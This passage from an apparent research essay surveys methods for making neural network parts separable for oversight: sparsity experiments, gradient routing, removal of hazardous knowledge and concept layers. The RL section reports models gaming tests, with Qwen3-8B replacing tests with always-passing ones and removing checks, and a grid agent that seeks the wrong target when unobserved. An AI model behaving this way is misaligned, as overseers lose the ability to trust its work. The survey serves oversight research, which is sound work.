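Even if an objective and a world model formed two structural modules, they would have to exchange signals. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tested how many links two modules can have before their functions mix. This earlier version of the two-digit experiment used sub-networks of 100 neurons each instead of 25. The network had to name the first digit if both were odd or both even, and the second digit otherwise, so each sub-network again needed only one bit about the other's digit.

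They used three measures of specialisation:

- **Retraining.** Each sub-network's output passed through a bottleneck of five neurons. Béna and Goodman retrained only the connections after the bottleneck to recognise one digit, then measured the accuracy.
- **Weight masks.** They searched for the 5% of weights that best recognised one digit and counted how many lay in each sub-network.
- **Correlation.** As in the later version, they compared a sub-network's activity across inputs that shared a digit.

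For each measure, they compared a sub-network's result for its own digit, $M_{own}$, with its result for the other digit, $M_{other}$:

$$S = \frac{M_{own} - M_{other}}{M_{own} + M_{other}}$$

If retraining gives 90% accuracy on a sub-network's own digit and 30% on the other, then $S = 0.6/1.2 = 0.5$. A value of 1 means the sub-network specialises completely in its own digit, and 0 means it doesn't specialise at all.

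When measured by retraining or correlation, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, close to its maximum of 0.5. At that point, fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction between the sub-networks remained. When measured with weight masks, specialisation rose substantially from a Q of about 0.4, or about 1,100 links in each direction. At a Q of 0.35 there could be almost no specialisation. These results come from ten repeats at each level of sparsity.

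The links may have had to be so sparse because so little information had to cross them. The threshold might be different for a task that required more communication, and Béna and Goodman suggest varying that requirement in future work. A planner and an objective would normally need to exchange more than one bit, so links sparse enough to force specialisation might also prevent the agent from planning well.

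In Béna and Goodman's later experiments with smaller modules, the modules did not specialise when the two digits were usually the same, because recognising one then usually identified the other. Objectives and surroundings are often correlated in a similar way. For example, people mostly pursue cooking goals in kitchens. When both modules received both digits, they specialised only if each was too small to recognise both alone. Large models may have enough spare capacity in each part to avoid this pressure to specialise.

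Specialisation also changed while the network was running. It fell as soon as modules with many links between them began to communicate, and it kept falling if the digits were noisy. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialise in it. An overseer's map of a model could therefore become wrong within a few steps.

### Boundaries set by labels

A trainer can also choose where the boundary goes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use labels on the training data to control which parts of a network learn from which examples. In simplified form, an example with label $k$ changes the weights $w_r$ in region $r$ by

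$$w_r \leftarrow w_r - \eta\, m_{k,r}\, \nabla_{w_r} L$$

where the mask $m_{k,r}$ is 1 if the region may learn from that example and 0 if it may not.

One of their networks compressed images of digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other, and penalized the sizes of the numbers. To check the division, they trained a separate decoder on only the half assigned to 5 to 9. It could reconstruct those digits, but its output for 0 to 4 was nearly constant. This is a strong result because a network trained on only five of the digits can normally reconstruct the other five.

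Another experiment came closer to the hoped-for goal module. An agent moved around a five-by-five grid with two kinds of target, called Diamond and Ghost, and the researchers wanted it to seek only Diamond. They could see which target it reached only in some episodes, and the agent could detect which episodes those were. Ordinary training with rewards taught it to avoid Ghost when observed and seek Ghost otherwise.

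Cloud and colleagues gave the agent two experts and a gating network that combined them. In labelled episodes, the outcome trained only the expert for the target the agent had reached. In the others, it trained the whole network. After training, they used the Diamond expert alone. With labels for 5% of targets, this expert performed about as well as the other practical methods did with 30%, and it still had some success with 1%.

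This separates two behaviours, but it doesn't separate an objective from knowledge. Each expert received the full state of the grid and could learn its own way of navigating. The overseer can remove the part that seeks Ghost but can't read an objective or insert a new one. The method also requires the remaining expert to act sensibly by itself, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't hold in general.

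Labels often affect more than the labelled examples. When Cloud and colleagues routed a language model's learning about the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, that dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this effect absorption. Once a region has useful features for a subject, the model uses them for related examples too, which makes learning the same features elsewhere less necessary. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but the region may also cover more than the labelled subject.

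### Removing knowledge by subject

Several successors apply routing to dangerous knowledge in language models. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved some units and attention heads for biology. Labelled biology articles updated only this reserved part, labelled articles on other subjects trained the model with it switched off, and uncertain ones updated the whole model. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

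At the same level of general ability, the model had less biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. Recovering the missing biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training after either routing or the strictest data filter, compared with 13 million after a standard method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

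Roland and colleagues used a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so that one training run could replace several runs on differently filtered data. They measured the knowledge left after removal as the share of ordinary training that would give the same loss. When only half the data had labels, this share was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering (lower is better). With complete labels, the two methods performed similarly in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

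The boundary is less useful where subjects overlap. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a dangerous skill may be impossible to separate cleanly from a wanted one when the two share much of their content, as weapons research and vaccine research do. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, called the results preliminary and had not used the method in its production models.

These methods have to be in place while a model learns, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge that a mixture-of-experts model already has. Labelled hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts, and general text updates only the original ones, with the removable experts switched off. The aim is for the hazardous knowledge in the original experts to decay from lack of use. The shared parts, including attention, stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge there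 would remain.

### Removing unwanted behaviour

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in a way its developers did not intend. They add two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to a trained model. A monitor flags some hacks. Flagged attempts update only one adapter, which the researchers later remove, and all other attempts update both. The monitor does not affect the reward, so hiding hacks from it earns the model no extra reward.

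In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles by returning a program and a test for it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, and the monitor detected only this kind of cheating. When the researchers penalised this cheating, the model learned to remove the check that it had used each number only once, and did so on about 26% of attempts. With routing, the model still cheated during training, on up to 38% of attempts, but almost never after they removed the adapter. When they removed an adapter without having routed the updates, the cheating rate was still about 22%.

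The result does not show that one adapter captured every kind of cheating, because the model had already found an easy, detectable hack and training put little pressure on it to find others. Better evidence comes from toy tasks where undetected hacks occurred. In one, a small model could earn extra reward by adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed "indeed". Across six such tasks, removing the adapter reduced both detectable and undetectable hacks.

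Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, and they don't measure how common such tasks are in practice. Their method can fail if what the adapter learns from detected hacks doesn't generalise to undetected ones. The adapter can also pick up useful skills, which are lost when it is removed. The method gives an overseer a way to remove a tendency that a monitor can at least partly recognise, whether or not an internal objective causes it.

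### Training on annotated concepts

Another approach builds named concepts, rather than removable regions, into a model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from the company Guide Labs. The team extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label passages with these concepts and applied it to more than a trillion tokens of text.

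Their model, Steerling-8B, has a concept layer between the main network and the output. In simplified form, the activity $h$ that reaches the output is a sum of concept directions $e_k$, each multiplied by the concept's strength $c_k$, plus a remainder $u$ for everything the list does not cover. The score of a possible next token $y$ then splits exactly into separate contributions:

$$h \cdot w_y = \sum_k c_k\,(e_k \cdot w_y) + u \cdot w_y$$

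where $w_y$ is the list of output weights for that token. An overseer can see how much each concept contributed and can strengthen or suppress it.

The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments over a thousandfold range of computation, the performance penalty did not grow with scale, and the model relied more on the named concepts and less on the remainder. This penalty is much smaller than that of the sparse language models.

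But the recipe divides the model's output, and the main network before the concept layer can stay as mixed as it was. A plan could form there, with only its next few words reaching the concept layer. Also, because the annotations describe what a text is about, a "deception" concept learned from them could activate when the model discusses a fraud trial and stay inactive when the model misleads a user about something else. The remainder could also hide what overseers are looking for, though it is shrinking.

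### What the trainer has to know first

The methods differ in how much they require the trainer to know about the boundary in advance.

| Method | What the trainer supplies | What the boundary tends to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Changing goals | Many objectives that use the same skills | What changes from what stays the same |
| Connection cost | A penalty strength and sometimes positions for the units | Parts that exchange few signals |
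| Gradient routing by Cloud and colleagues | A region for each category and labels for some examples | Labelled categories |
| Removable modules by Roland and colleagues | Subject labels for much of the text | Subjects |
| Removable adapter by Ward and colleagues | A monitor that catches some unwanted behaviour | Flagged behaviour and whatever the model treats as similar |
| Concept layer by Madsen and colleagues | A list of concepts and an annotator | Contributions of named concepts to the output |

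Labels work best for dangerous skills, because people can identify the texts that teach them. Objectives are harder to label. An episode in which an agent reaches a diamond teaches it both where diamonds are and that they are worth reaching, so a single label on the episode cannot send the two lessons to different modules. A monitor also cannot flag an objective that has not yet affected behaviour.

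A trainer could instead use errors in predicting what happens next to update only a world model, and errors in predicting reward to update only a goal module. In the test agent, this would set the boundary between the two modules by design, and the trainer could use the slippery tiles to test whether it held. But it would separate only the objective that the trainer had specified. If the agent also developed an objective of its own, that objective could form in the planner, which has to learn from information about both the world and the reward.
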